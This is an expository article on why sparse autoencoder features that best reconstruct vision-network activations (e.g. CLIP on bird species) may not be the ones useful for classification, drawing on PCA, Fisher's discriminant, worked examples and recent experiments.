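# Why the features that best reconstruct a network's activations may not be the ones that classify

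## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how its features are used to classify

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the internal activations of a larger network from a few active units at a time. Researchers took up SAEs to interpret trained networks, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE's units more often respond to one recognisable property, such as a white throat on a bird. Researchers have since begun to use these units to classify, for example to tell bird species apart. Because SAE training doesn't optimise for classification, the units that contribute most to rebuilding an activation may not be the ones a classifier needs.

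A vision network might turn a photograph of a herring gull into a vector of 768 numbers, and an SAE might rebuild that vector with 99% of its variation intact, including the water, the pose, and the grey and white body. If the missing 1% held the red spot on the bill, where a ring-billed gull has a black band, a classifier that reads the rebuilt vector could still recognize a gull but could no longer identify the species.

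That case is invented, but experiments show a milder version. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, on photographs of 200 bird species. CLIP named the right species for 51.76% of the photographs, but for only 48.08% when they replaced CLIP's own vector with an SAE's reconstruction. Ordinary inaccuracy in the reconstructions may explain part of the drop, since the SAEs missed between roughly 12% and 30% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the size of the model.

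### Activations, features and dictionaries

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. The backbone is the network under study, and researchers usually keep it frozen. A vision transformer, the most common backbone below, divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each one. It also computes an activation for an extra "class token" that gathers information about the whole image.

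Most work on SAEs assumes that a backbone represents properties of its input as directions in this space of activations. In the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, the activation is a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … ,

where each wᵢ is the direction of one feature and fᵢ is the value of that feature for the input at hand. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. A network can still represent more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Overlap has a price: anyone who reads off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. The price stays low when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any one input. Few photographs contain both a gull's bill and a tractor's wheel.

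For this reason an SAE has more hidden units than the activation has dimensions. Chatzoudis and colleagues used 3,072 units for CLIP's 768 dimensions, and other groups have used 8,192 or 24,576. Each unit, with the direction it adds to the reconstruction, is called a latent, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. Because there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them can rebuild the same activation, so a sparsity requirement is needed to select among them.

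Many papers call latents "features", but the two don't always correspond. A feature is a property that the backbone represents, whether or not any latent captures it.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder E turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder D turns that list back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, b is a learned offset close to the average activation, and σ is the function that makes most entries of z zero. (Some versions place the offsets a little differently.) SAE designs differ mainly in σ and in how they enforce sparsity, and Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared several. In the older design σ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

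‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latent values, and λ sets its weight. Because the penalty grows with the size of the latent values, it also shrinks those that should be active. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this side effect as feature shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. Instead of using a penalty, the TopK design keeps the k largest latent values, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error. Chatzoudis and colleagues set k to 64 for the smaller of their two CLIP models and to 256 for the larger.

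Practical recipes add further terms to the loss. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which fits a TopK SAE to every layer of a vision transformer, includes an auxiliary loss to discourage dead latents, which never become active. None of these losses uses class labels. Training rewards a latent for reducing squared error, whether it tracks the species of a bird or the colour of the sky behind it.

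### Measuring a reconstruction

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so papers usually divide it by their variance. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. Values above 1 are possible, and Chatzoudis and colleagues ran into one.

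L0 is usually the average number of latents active per input. In a TopK SAE it equals k, while under an L1 penalty it depends on λ. The definition varies between papers, however. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), L0 is the share of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser code.

An SAE can have a good FVU and still reconstruct some directions poorly. FVU averages over directions, weighting each by its variance, so one dominant direction can largely determine the score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction holds 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. They did not test classification in this case, but the FVU would not have revealed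 a problem with it.

High explained variance is also weak evidence that a dictionary is rich. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports explained variance of 0.9998 for the class token after an early block of a vision transformer. Only 0.07% of the SAE's 24,576 latents, or about 17, were alive. About 16 were active per image, so the SAE must have used nearly the same latents to reconstruct the class token for every image.

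### How latents enter a classification

The most direct way to classify with an SAE's features is to train a probe (a simple classifier, usually logistic regression) on the latent values z with labelled examples. Its accuracy can then be compared with that of the same kind of probe trained on the raw activations x. If the probe on latents does worse, the encoder has discarded information about the classes or put it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. If it does better, the classes have become easier to separate with a linear rule, but the SAE has not added information, since the encoder computes z from x alone. Olson and colleagues saw both outcomes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images, accuracy rose from 83.23% on raw activations to 83.84% on latents. For a ResNet, an older convolutional design,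 it fell from 80.14% to 78.28%. They also suspect that more careful tuning would raise the scores on raw activations, so the small gain for DINOv2 is weak evidence that latents classify better.

Another method, used in the bird experiment above, replaces x with the reconstruction x̂ and leaves the classifier unchanged. If accuracy falls, the classifier relied on something in the error x − x̂. This test is harsher than probing because a new probe can give a large weight to a faint but useful latent, while a fixed classifier cannot adjust to the reconstruction. In addition, x̂ is a linear function of z, so any linear rule that works on x̂ has an equivalent that works on z. Given enough labelled data, a probe on the latents should therefore do at least as well as any linear classifier on the reconstruction, and it may do well where replacement fails.

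Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions does not always hurt performance. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports that this lowered the backbone's loss at some layers of CLIP and DINO, perhaps because the SAE had removed noise. The measured effect also depends on the score. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* trains a probe on the original CLIP vectors, runs it on the reconstructions and counts how often the predicted class stays the same, so a reconstruction lowers the score even when it corrects one of the probe's mistakes.

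Researchers can also edit the latents themselves. To remove a latent, they set its value to zero, decode, and run the rest of the backbone on the result. If accuracy falls, that is evidence that the classifier depended on what the latent contributed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) did this with a classifier for 70 families of aircraft and included two controls that any such experiment needs. One removes a random latent instead of the chosen one. The other encodes and decodes without removing anything, so that damage from reconstruction is not mistaken for an effect of the latent. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance on test images, but Sharma had already fine-tuned the backbone on the same aircraft families, so that figure may not carry over to a general-purpose backbone that was not trained specifically to separate them. Sharma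 also picked the eight latents partly because people could recognise what they showed, such as landing gear or fuselage windows, and the latents that matter most to the classifier may be different ones.

Amplifying latents works the other way round. Chatzoudis and colleagues multiply every active latent by a factor γ, decode, and subtract the ordinary reconstruction, which leaves a vector v = (γ − 1)Dz. They add λ times this vector to the original activation (their λ is a step size and has nothing to do with the L1 penalty) and then restore the activation's length. If e = x̂ − x is the reconstruction error and α = λ(γ − 1), the sum before rescaling is

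x + λv = x + α(x − b) + αe.

The formula shows why this edit can raise accuracy where replacement lowers it. The edit keeps both the original x and the error, and exaggerates whatever sets the image apart from the average. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small everyday images, the best setting of γ and λ gives an α of about 1.05, so the error enters at slightly more than full size while the deviation from the average roughly doubles. On the bird photographs, amplification raised the smaller CLIP model's accuracy by 0.93 points, whereas replacement lowered it by 3.68, so judging the SAE by either result alone would have been misleading.

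### CLIP's zero-shot classification and the datasets

CLIP suits these experiments because it can classify images without any training on labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification. Its image encoder and text encoder map into a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. To set up a classifier, one writes a short prompt for each class k, such as "a photo of a herring gull", and the text encoder turns it into a vector wₖ, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) explains. CLIP then predicts the class whose wₖ makes the smallest angle with the image's vector. The class vectors come from text alone, so they stay the same when an SAE changes the image's vector, and any damage to that vector directly affects the predictions.

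The experiments on CLIP repeatedly use three datasets. Two are coarse-grained. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, split evenly into 100 classes, including tractors, forests and snakes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The third dataset, CUB-200, used in the bird experiment, is fine-grained and has 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

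*Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) defines fine-grained recognition as telling apart subordinate categories that differ little from one another but whose own members vary a good deal. The cues are often small and local, such as a patch of colour or a texture. Wang and colleagues count ImageNet and Caltech101 as generic datasets, and collections of pets, cars, flowers, dishes and aircraft as fine-grained. Usage varies, however, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the classes of CIFAR-100 fine-grained, which makes sense compared with the ten broad classes of the related CIFAR-10 but not with 200 species of bird.

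The coarse datasets also contain some fine distinctions. For example, CLIP confuses men with boys in CIFAR-100, where a face may cover only a few pixels. CUB-200 has about 59 photographs per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-100, and their resolution is much higher. Comparing the two datasets therefore does not isolate the effect of how fine the class distinctions are.

### The reconstruction-task gap

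The features salient for reconstruction need not be the most useful ones for prediction, a mismatch that Chatzoudis and colleagues named the "reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap". It can be defined more exactly for a given layer of the backbone, classification task and number m. Among the directions along which the layer represents features, let R be the set of m that reconstruct the activations with the least squared error, and let T be the set of m that give a linear classifier the highest accuracy. The reconstruction-task gap is the mismatch between R and T, and its size is the accuracy from T minus the accuracy from R.

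On this definition, the gap depends on both the layer and the task, so one layer may show a wide gap for telling bird species apart and none for telling birds from lorries. It also depends on m, because with enough directions R captures the whole activation and the gap closes. Nobody can measure the gap exactly as defined, because no complete list of a backbone's features exists. Experiments usually use the latents of one trained dictionary instead, and compare a selection made with labels to one made without them. This can understate the gap, because both selections miss any feature that no latent captures.

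Whether a latent is easy to interpret is a separate question from whether it helps to classify. Chatzoudis and colleagues examined one that is easy to describe because it responds to birds with grey upper parts and white underparts. It was active on 29 of 30 images of western gulls, 27 of 30 of California gulls and 25 of 30 of herring gulls, so knowing that it is active hardly helps to tell these gulls apart. Another latent might separate them well even if nobody could put into words what it responds to.

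An SAE can also hurt classification simply because it reconstructs poorly overall. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on all three datasets together, its FVU on the bird photographs was about 1.93, nearly twice the error of always guessing the average, and amplifying its latents lowered accuracy. Reconstruction that poor is enough to explain the failure. To tell whether an SAE loses what the classifier needs in particular, one has to hold the amount of error fixed and examine what information is lost. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) takes a step towards this by matching the FVU of competing methods before comparing them on other measures. A stricter check would add random noise to the activations until its FVU equals the SAE's. The SAE merely reconstructs poorly if the noise lowers the classifier's accuracy just as much as the SAE does, but if the noise lowers it less, the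 SAE's error falls disproportionately on what the classifier needs.

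## Why explaining variance differs from separating classes

The importance of a direction in activation space for reconstruction depends on how much the activations vary along it, because leaving it out adds that variance to the squared error. For classification, a direction is useful if the classes lie far apart along it compared with how widely each class spreads. Principal component analysis optimises the first quantity and Fisher's linear discriminant optimises the second. Both methods are much older than SAEs.

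### Principal components and Fisher's discriminant

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the variance along a direction w of length 1 is wᵀΣw. The first m principal components give the smallest squared reconstruction error of any m directions, so no linear autoencoder limited to m dimensions can have a smaller error than PCA.

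Fisher's linear discriminant also uses the class labels. It maximises a ratio, which *Gender Effect on Face Recognition for a Large Longitudinal Database* (2018) sets beside PCA as a remedy for PCA's blindness to labels:

J(w) = wᵀBw ÷ wᵀWw.

Here B is the between-class covariance, which measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean. W is the within-class covariance, which measures how far the members of each class lie from their class's mean. The total covariance is Σ = B + W. PCA therefore maximises the sum of the between-class and within-class variance, while Fisher's method maximises the ratio of the first to the second. If every class spreads widely around the same mean, the sum is large and the ratio is zero.

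The ratio J does not depend on units. Multiplying one coordinate by ten moves its class means ten times as far apart and spreads each class ten times as widely, so J stays the same. But the coordinate's variance grows a hundredfold, which may be enough to make it the first principal component. How well an autoencoder preserves a feature therefore depends on the scale at which the backbone represents it.

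Statisticians have long known that PCA is a risky first step before classification. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) notes that nothing guarantees that the top components separate classes well. *GO-LDA* (2023) classified six standard datasets using one direction at a time, and the first discriminant direction gave much higher accuracy than the first principal component. But the top components can also be the useful ones. In *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), which classifies job descriptions from word embeddings, accuracy rose steeply over the first ten principal components. The outcome depends on whether the differences between classes are among the larger sources of variation in the data.

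### A worked example

Suppose a set of photographs shows four equally common bird species, two of gulls and two of terns, and a network's activation has three independent coordinates. The first represents the background of the photograph and has a variance of 16. The second represents the coarse class, with a value of +2 for gulls and −2 for terns, so its variance is 4. The third represents a small mark that separates the two species within each group, with a value of +0.5 or −0.5, so its variance is 0.25. The total variance is 20.25.

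PCA ranks the background first, the coarse class second and the mark last. The first two explain 20/20.25 = 98.8% of the variance. A classifier given only those two can always tell gulls from terns, but it gets the species of gull right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

Fisher's ratio ranks the coordinates differently. The background scores zero because its average is the same for all four species. The other two coordinates don't vary within a species, so their ratios are infinite. With measurement noise of variance 0.01 in each, the ratios would be 400 for the coarse class and 25 for the mark. The mark has only a sixty-fourth of the background's variance, but a ratio of 25 is ample for separating the species, since it puts each one five standard deviations from the midpoint between them.

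With m = 2, R contains the background and the coarse class, and T contains the coarse class and the mark. Accuracy on the four species is 50% from R and 100% from T, so the reconstruction-task gap defined above is 50 points. With m = 3, both sets contain all three features and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero at m = 2 if the task is only to tell gulls from terns.

The two criteria select the same features when the background varies less. If its variance is 0.1, the coarse class and the mark explain the most variance. Together they account for 4.25/4.35 = 97.7% of it and identify all four species. The explained variance is slightly lower than before, but the accuracy is twice as high.

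A larger mark can also change the ranking. At ±5, its variance is 25, which puts it first, ahead of the background at 16. The top two coordinates then explain 41/45 = 91.1% of the variance, but a classifier given only those two can no longer tell gulls from terns. Fine distinctions can therefore have high variance, and are at risk only where the backbone represents them weakly compared with everything else.

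The coordinates of real activations are rarely independent, which complicates the choice of T. Suppose the mark's coordinate holds the sum of the mark and the background. A classifier can then recover the mark only by subtracting the background, so it needs the background coordinate even though that coordinate alone doesn't help identify the species. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, the best direction in Fisher's method is W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), and multiplying by W⁻¹ performs the subtraction automatically.

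### Measuring the mismatch in images

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, investigated whether real photographs resemble the version of the example with the large background. They studied autoencoders that rebuild an image's pixels from a short code of K numbers. Their analysis begins with a linear network that has to classify and reconstruct from the same code. Let X hold one image per column and Y the matching class labels. An encoder E computes the code, from which a classifier C predicts the labels and a decoder D predicts the pixels. Training minimises

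‖CEX − Y‖² + λ‖DEX − X‖²,

where λ is the weight on reconstruction (it is not the λ of the L1 penalty). As λ approaches zero, the solution becomes ordinary least squares, the best linear fit to the labels. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes PCA. In between, the code shifts continuously from one to the other.

If the best code is the same for every λ, the two tasks are perfectly aligned. Balestriero and LeCun derived the exact condition for this from two tables that have an entry for every pair of images. XᵀX records how similar the pixels of two images are. YᵀY, with the usual coding of labels, is 1 where two images share a class and 0 elsewhere. The tasks are aligned if and only if the K leading eigenvectors of the two tables span the same space. No dataset they examined met this condition, so they introduced a graded measure,

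alignment(k) = ‖YᵀYPₖ‖² ÷ ‖YᵀYP‖²,

where Pₖ contains the first k eigenvectors of XᵀX and P contains all of them. The measure gives the share of the recoverable class structure that remains when one keeps only the k directions most useful for rebuilding pixels. It rises with k and reaches 1 when nothing is left out. A value of 1 at a small k means that those few directions serve a linear classifier as well as the full image would, which may still be badly.

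Suppose the three-coordinate example has many images. With labels for all four species, alignment is 0 at k = 1, one half at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3. With labels only for gulls and terns, it is already 1 at k = 2. The finer labels therefore halve the alignment at k = 2, even though the images are the same.

Balestriero and LeCun computed the measure for seven datasets. For images without a background, the two tasks were closely aligned even when k was 20% of the number of input dimensions. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, especially at small k. For Tiny-ImageNet, alignment rose only in proportion to k, so a linear code would need as many numbers as the image itself to keep all the class structure.

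The comparison between the CIFAR datasets bears most directly on fine-grained recognition, because both contain photographs of the same size from the same source. The control is imperfect, though, because the datasets share no photographs or classes, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the drop in alignment to the number of classes, since separating more classes takes more directions. A hundred classes with nothing in common might therefore lower alignment just as much. A cleaner test would use only CIFAR-100 and compare five classes that resemble one another, such as five kinds of tree, with five that do not.

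### Accuracy from the top and bottom of the spectrum

Alignment concerns linear classifiers, so Balestriero and LeCun also trained a small convolutional network, ResNet9, on filtered images. They kept only the directions of greatest variance in one version of each image, and only those of least variance in another. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the top directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions that explain 20%.

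Since 90% and 20% add up to more than 100%, the two versions share some directions, and the result is easier to interpret by what each version lacks. Removing the bottom 10% of the variance hurt classification more than removing the top 80%. The top directions hold smooth patches of light and colour, while edges and fine texture are in directions that explain less variance. Classification was better with the bottom directions on every dataset except those without backgrounds.

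However, this comparison selects directions by their share of variance, not by their number. In natural photographs, variance falls very steeply across principal components, so the bottom 20% of it is spread over far more directions than the top 90%, and the network given the bottom directions had many more numbers to work with. The experiment is good evidence that explained variance is a poor guide to how much class information an image retains. It does not show that a typical bottom direction is more useful to a classifier than a typical top one, because the gap defined above compares equal numbers of directions and this experiment does not.

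Autoencoders also learn high-variance directions first. Balestriero and LeCun tracked several deep autoencoders through training and found that they learned the lowest-variance directions exponentially more slowly than the highest-variance ones. If training stops once the reconstructions look good, the reconstructions may still lack much of what a classifier needs.

In a further experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of larger autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. The two models in each pair had identical settings, except that one also had a linear classifier attached to its code and learned from the labels. Among models with the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error alone therefore cannot identify the better code. The experiment does not show that training without labels would produce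 such a range by chance, because the better models had learned from labels. Ghandikota, in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, has since proposed a measure of this spread in accuracy across models that differ in their decoders, learning rates, random seeds and use of labels.

Balestriero and LeCun attribute the result to the size of the code. A large enough code can hold both the high-variance directions and those that separate classes, so neither has to be left out. The size required grows with the resolution of the images and the complexity of their backgrounds.

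### Masking and prediction in latent space

More recent theoretical work examines whether a different training target can correct the ranking without labels. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write many training methods as a single loss whose target determines what information a representation must preserve. The target is the label for a classifier and the input itself for an SAE, whose sparsity penalty only constrains the form of the representation. Other methods predict something else, such as a hidden part of the input.

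A masked autoencoder (MAE) sees part of an image and predicts the rest. Balestriero and LeCun found that masking raised alignment on CIFAR-100, where it had been poor, but that most masks lowered it on a set of handwritten digits, where it had been good. They also proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input does not change a linear autoencoder's alignment, because the noise is equal in every direction and so leaves their order unchanged.

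Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show why masking can help. Consider a linear autoencoder whose code is a single number, computed along a direction w. Training without masks favours directions with a large wᵀΣw, the same quantity as in PCA. When the autoencoder has to predict a random fraction ρ of the coordinates from the others, the corresponding quantity is

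ρ(1 − ρ) wᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)w,

where diag Σ contains the variances of the individual coordinates. Subtracting it leaves only the covariances between coordinates. Noise confined to one coordinate therefore counts for nothing, however large it is, because no other coordinate helps to predict it. A feature that affects many coordinates at once still counts.

For data with one class direction and noise whose strength varies across coordinates, Medina Moreira and colleagues proved that the masked autoencoder finds a direction whose overlap with the class direction stays above zero, once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of coordinates. Under further conditions on the noise, PCA's overlap shrinks to zero whatever that multiple is. PCA also finds the class direction when the noise is equally strong in every coordinate, so its failure comes from the unevenness. The researchers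 also trained a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10 without masks, and its reconstruction error kept falling while the accuracy of a linear probe got worse.

Masking would not help an autoencoder learn the mark in the three-coordinate example. The coordinates are independent, so every covariance between them is zero and the visible ones do not help to predict the masked ones. Likewise, masking helps a model learn a small local cue, such as the spot on a gull's bill, only if the rest of the picture helps to predict it.

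A joint-embedding method such as DINO or BYOL alters each image in two random ways, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give both versions similar representations, without reconstructing the input. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves linear versions of both approaches exactly and finds that reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features have low variance, and joint embedding when those features have high variance.

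Suppose that, for the gulls and terns, the alterations add random variation to the background and leave the other two coordinates unchanged, and that the code has room for two numbers. By their formulas, a reconstruction method that has to recover the original from the altered version drops the background only if the added variance is more than 16/0.25 − 1 = 63 times the background's own. A joint-embedding method drops it if there is any added variance at all, but someone must know in advance what is irrelevant. If the alterations also disturb the mark, as random recolouring might when the mark is a patch of colour, a joint-embedding method can discard the mark instead.

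In the model that Van Assel and colleagues analyse, both label-free approaches still need suitable alterations even with unlimited data, whereas a supervised classifier learns to ignore irrelevant features given enough samples, whatever the alterations.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested trained networks on ImageNet photographs that they had pixelated, blurred or covered with noise. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for an MAE, 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. The order fits the theory, but pixelation and blur also destroy detail that distinguishes the classes, so the test changes more than the irrelevant features.

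Predicting a representation instead of pixels introduces a different bias in which features a network keeps. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to predict its own representation of the next observation, such as the next frames of a video. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that under ideal training and with limited room, a JEPA keeps the set of features whose present values carry the most information about that set's next values. A traffic light that changes at random may stay in the representation because it helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. This criterion doesn't depend on whether the features are useful for classification. Levy and colleagues describe an experiment where a small pattern, fixed within each sequence, took over most of the representation. In a video of a gull, the species and a static background are both predictable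 because they stay the same from frame to frame.

### From narrow pixel autoencoders to SAEs

Balestriero and LeCun's results concern codes that are short compared with the image, and much of the mismatch depends on that. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, isolate this factor in a small simulation. A four-dimensional signal and an unrelated four-dimensional distractor together produce 20 observed numbers. An autoencoder with a four-number code recovered the signal well when the distractor was weak and lost it when the distractor was strong. PCA showed that the signal had moved from components 1 to 4 to components 5 to 8. Those later components recovered it better than a JEPA did, so a code twice as wide would have kept it. The simulation is linear, and PCA separates its signal and distractor cleanly, which may not be the case for real images.

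An SAE is wider than its input. A linear autoencoder of that width could copy the input exactly, so the ranking by variance would no longer matter. An SAE is limited by the number of latents that can be active on one input, but it can still preserve the mark under this limit. With six latents, two for the background (one for each sign) and one for each of the four species, an SAE could rebuild every input in the example exactly with only two latents active, and a classifier could then read the species directly. PCA can't do this because it uses the same directions for every input.

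The other difference is that an SAE rebuilds activations instead of pixels. Training a backbone changes the scale of its features, and scale decides their rank in reconstruction. A network trained to tell species apart may have enlarged the mark from ±0.5 to ±5, which would put it first, while a network trained for another purpose is less likely to have done so. In the word embeddings mentioned earlier, which are a trained representation, the top components were the useful ones. A single direction can also dominate trained activations, as in Qwen-2.5-7B. Researchers could check a given backbone by computing alignment(k) on its activations, which requires labels but no SAE.

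An SAE still trains on squared error, so in the example a latent that captures the mark reduces the error by at most 0.25 per input, compared with 16 for one that captures the background. The mark accounts for only 1.2% of the variance, and the SAEs in the bird experiment had errors many times that size. Whether an SAE loses the mark also depends on how often each feature occurs and how many latents can be active at once.

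## Which features a sparse dictionary leaves out

Even a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents can leave out useful features, such as the small mark that separates two species of gull. A backbone may represent more features than the dictionary has latents, and only a few latents can be active on any one input. There is also little training signal for a faint or rare feature, because capturing it barely lowers the loss.

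### How much a latent lowers the loss

Suppose that a feature's direction is at right angles to those of all other features, and that the feature appears in a fraction p of inputs, always with the value a. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction has an extra squared error of a² on each of those inputs. A latent that captures the feature perfectly therefore lowers the expected squared error by

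p a².

A latent for a background texture that appears in half of all photographs with a value of 2 reduces the mean squared reconstruction error by 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. A latent for a mark that only one of 200 equally common species carries, with a value of 0.5, reduces it by 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125. The texture's reduction is 1,600 times as large, with a factor of 100 from its frequency and 16 from its squared value. The offset b can supply a feature's average without any latent, which lowers the reduction to p(1 − p)a², where p is the feature's frequency and a is its value. This halves the texture's reduction and hardly changes the mark's, so the ratio falls to about 800.

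If each of the 200 species has its own mark, the 200 latents for these marks together lower the error by 0.25. The single texture latent lowers it by eight times as much, even though identifying every species may depend on the marks. Finer classes make this worse, since a feature unique to one of C equally common classes can't appear in more than 1/C of the images. A mark's frequency also depends on the images used to train the SAE. If only one photograph in 50 shows a bird, the mark's p falls to 0.0001 and its value to 0.000025.

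However, features that separate fine classes need not be rare. Eight independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the species, can combine in 256 ways, enough to give each of 200 species a different combination. A backbone that represents birds through such shared attributes would supply a much stronger training signal than one that relies on marks unique to each species.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, extend the argument to a whole dictionary. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles. The expected loss is then

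p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … ,

where nᵢ is the number of latents for feature i and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it is present. If every feature is simply on or off and all have the same size, one latent per feature is enough, and the best dictionary of N latents captures the N most frequent features. With features of different sizes, the same reasoning ranks them by p a². A dictionary of 3,072 latents would then include the mark only if fewer than 3,072 features had a higher value.

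Some features can use many latents. Hue, for instance, can take any position on a colour wheel. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which the most frequent feature behaved this way, and the dictionary captured only 3 million features. A very wide dictionary might therefore contain many shades of water and still have no latent for the mark on a bill. Michaud and colleagues have not settled whether this happens in practice. On artificial shapes where the distance from the centre also varied, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. If real features are like this, they would not use up many latents.

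### When a latent becomes active

A latent in the dictionary contributes only on inputs where it is active. Under an L1 penalty, SAEs usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, since otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions. For a feature at right angles to the rest, the loss on an input where the feature has value a and its latent has value z is

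(a − z)² + λz.

The loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2 if that number is positive, and at z = 0 otherwise, so the latent is active only if a exceeds λ/2. When it is active, it lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)², so the average reduction is p(a − λ/2)². With λ = 0.5, this average is about 1.53 for the texture and 0.00031 for the mark, and the ratio between them grows from 1,600 to 4,900. If λ is 1 or more, a separate latent for the mark does not lower the loss.

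Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves a related result for whole dictionaries. At a local optimum of training, adding latents cannot lower the loss if the reconstruction error on every input has a length of at most λ/2. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so the threshold is λ in the paper.) The threshold applies to the whole error, however, so a faint mark too small to cross it alone can still do so in a latent that mixes it with other missing features.

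In a TopK SAE, a latent instead has to be among the k largest to be active. If the features are at right angles, keeping the k largest values also minimizes the reconstruction error, because each active latent with value a reduces the squared error by a². A mark with a value of 0.5 is then kept only on images where fewer than k other features have larger values. A gull's mark might be kept when the bird is in front of a plain sky but dropped when it is in front of a reed bed, where more features have large values. If a share p of all images contain the mark, and it is kept on a share q of those, its latent reduces the average error by pqa².

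These calculations assume that features are at right angles and that the encoder always finds the best latent values, but neither assumption holds exactly in a real SAE.

### Experiments with known features

Researchers build artificial activations from known features to check which of those features an SAE recovers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random positive weights. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the width and sparsity matched the data. All features were equally frequent in one version of the data, while the other had a long tail of rare features, with frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000.

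The comparison included TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE has smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself.

With the long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The p a² argument predicts this, since the frequent and rare features had the same distribution of sizes. An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct fairly well because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. Yet TopK explained no more variance than designs that recovered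 a fifth as many features, so explained variance did not show which dictionary was better.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Differences in frequency can't explain this failure. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

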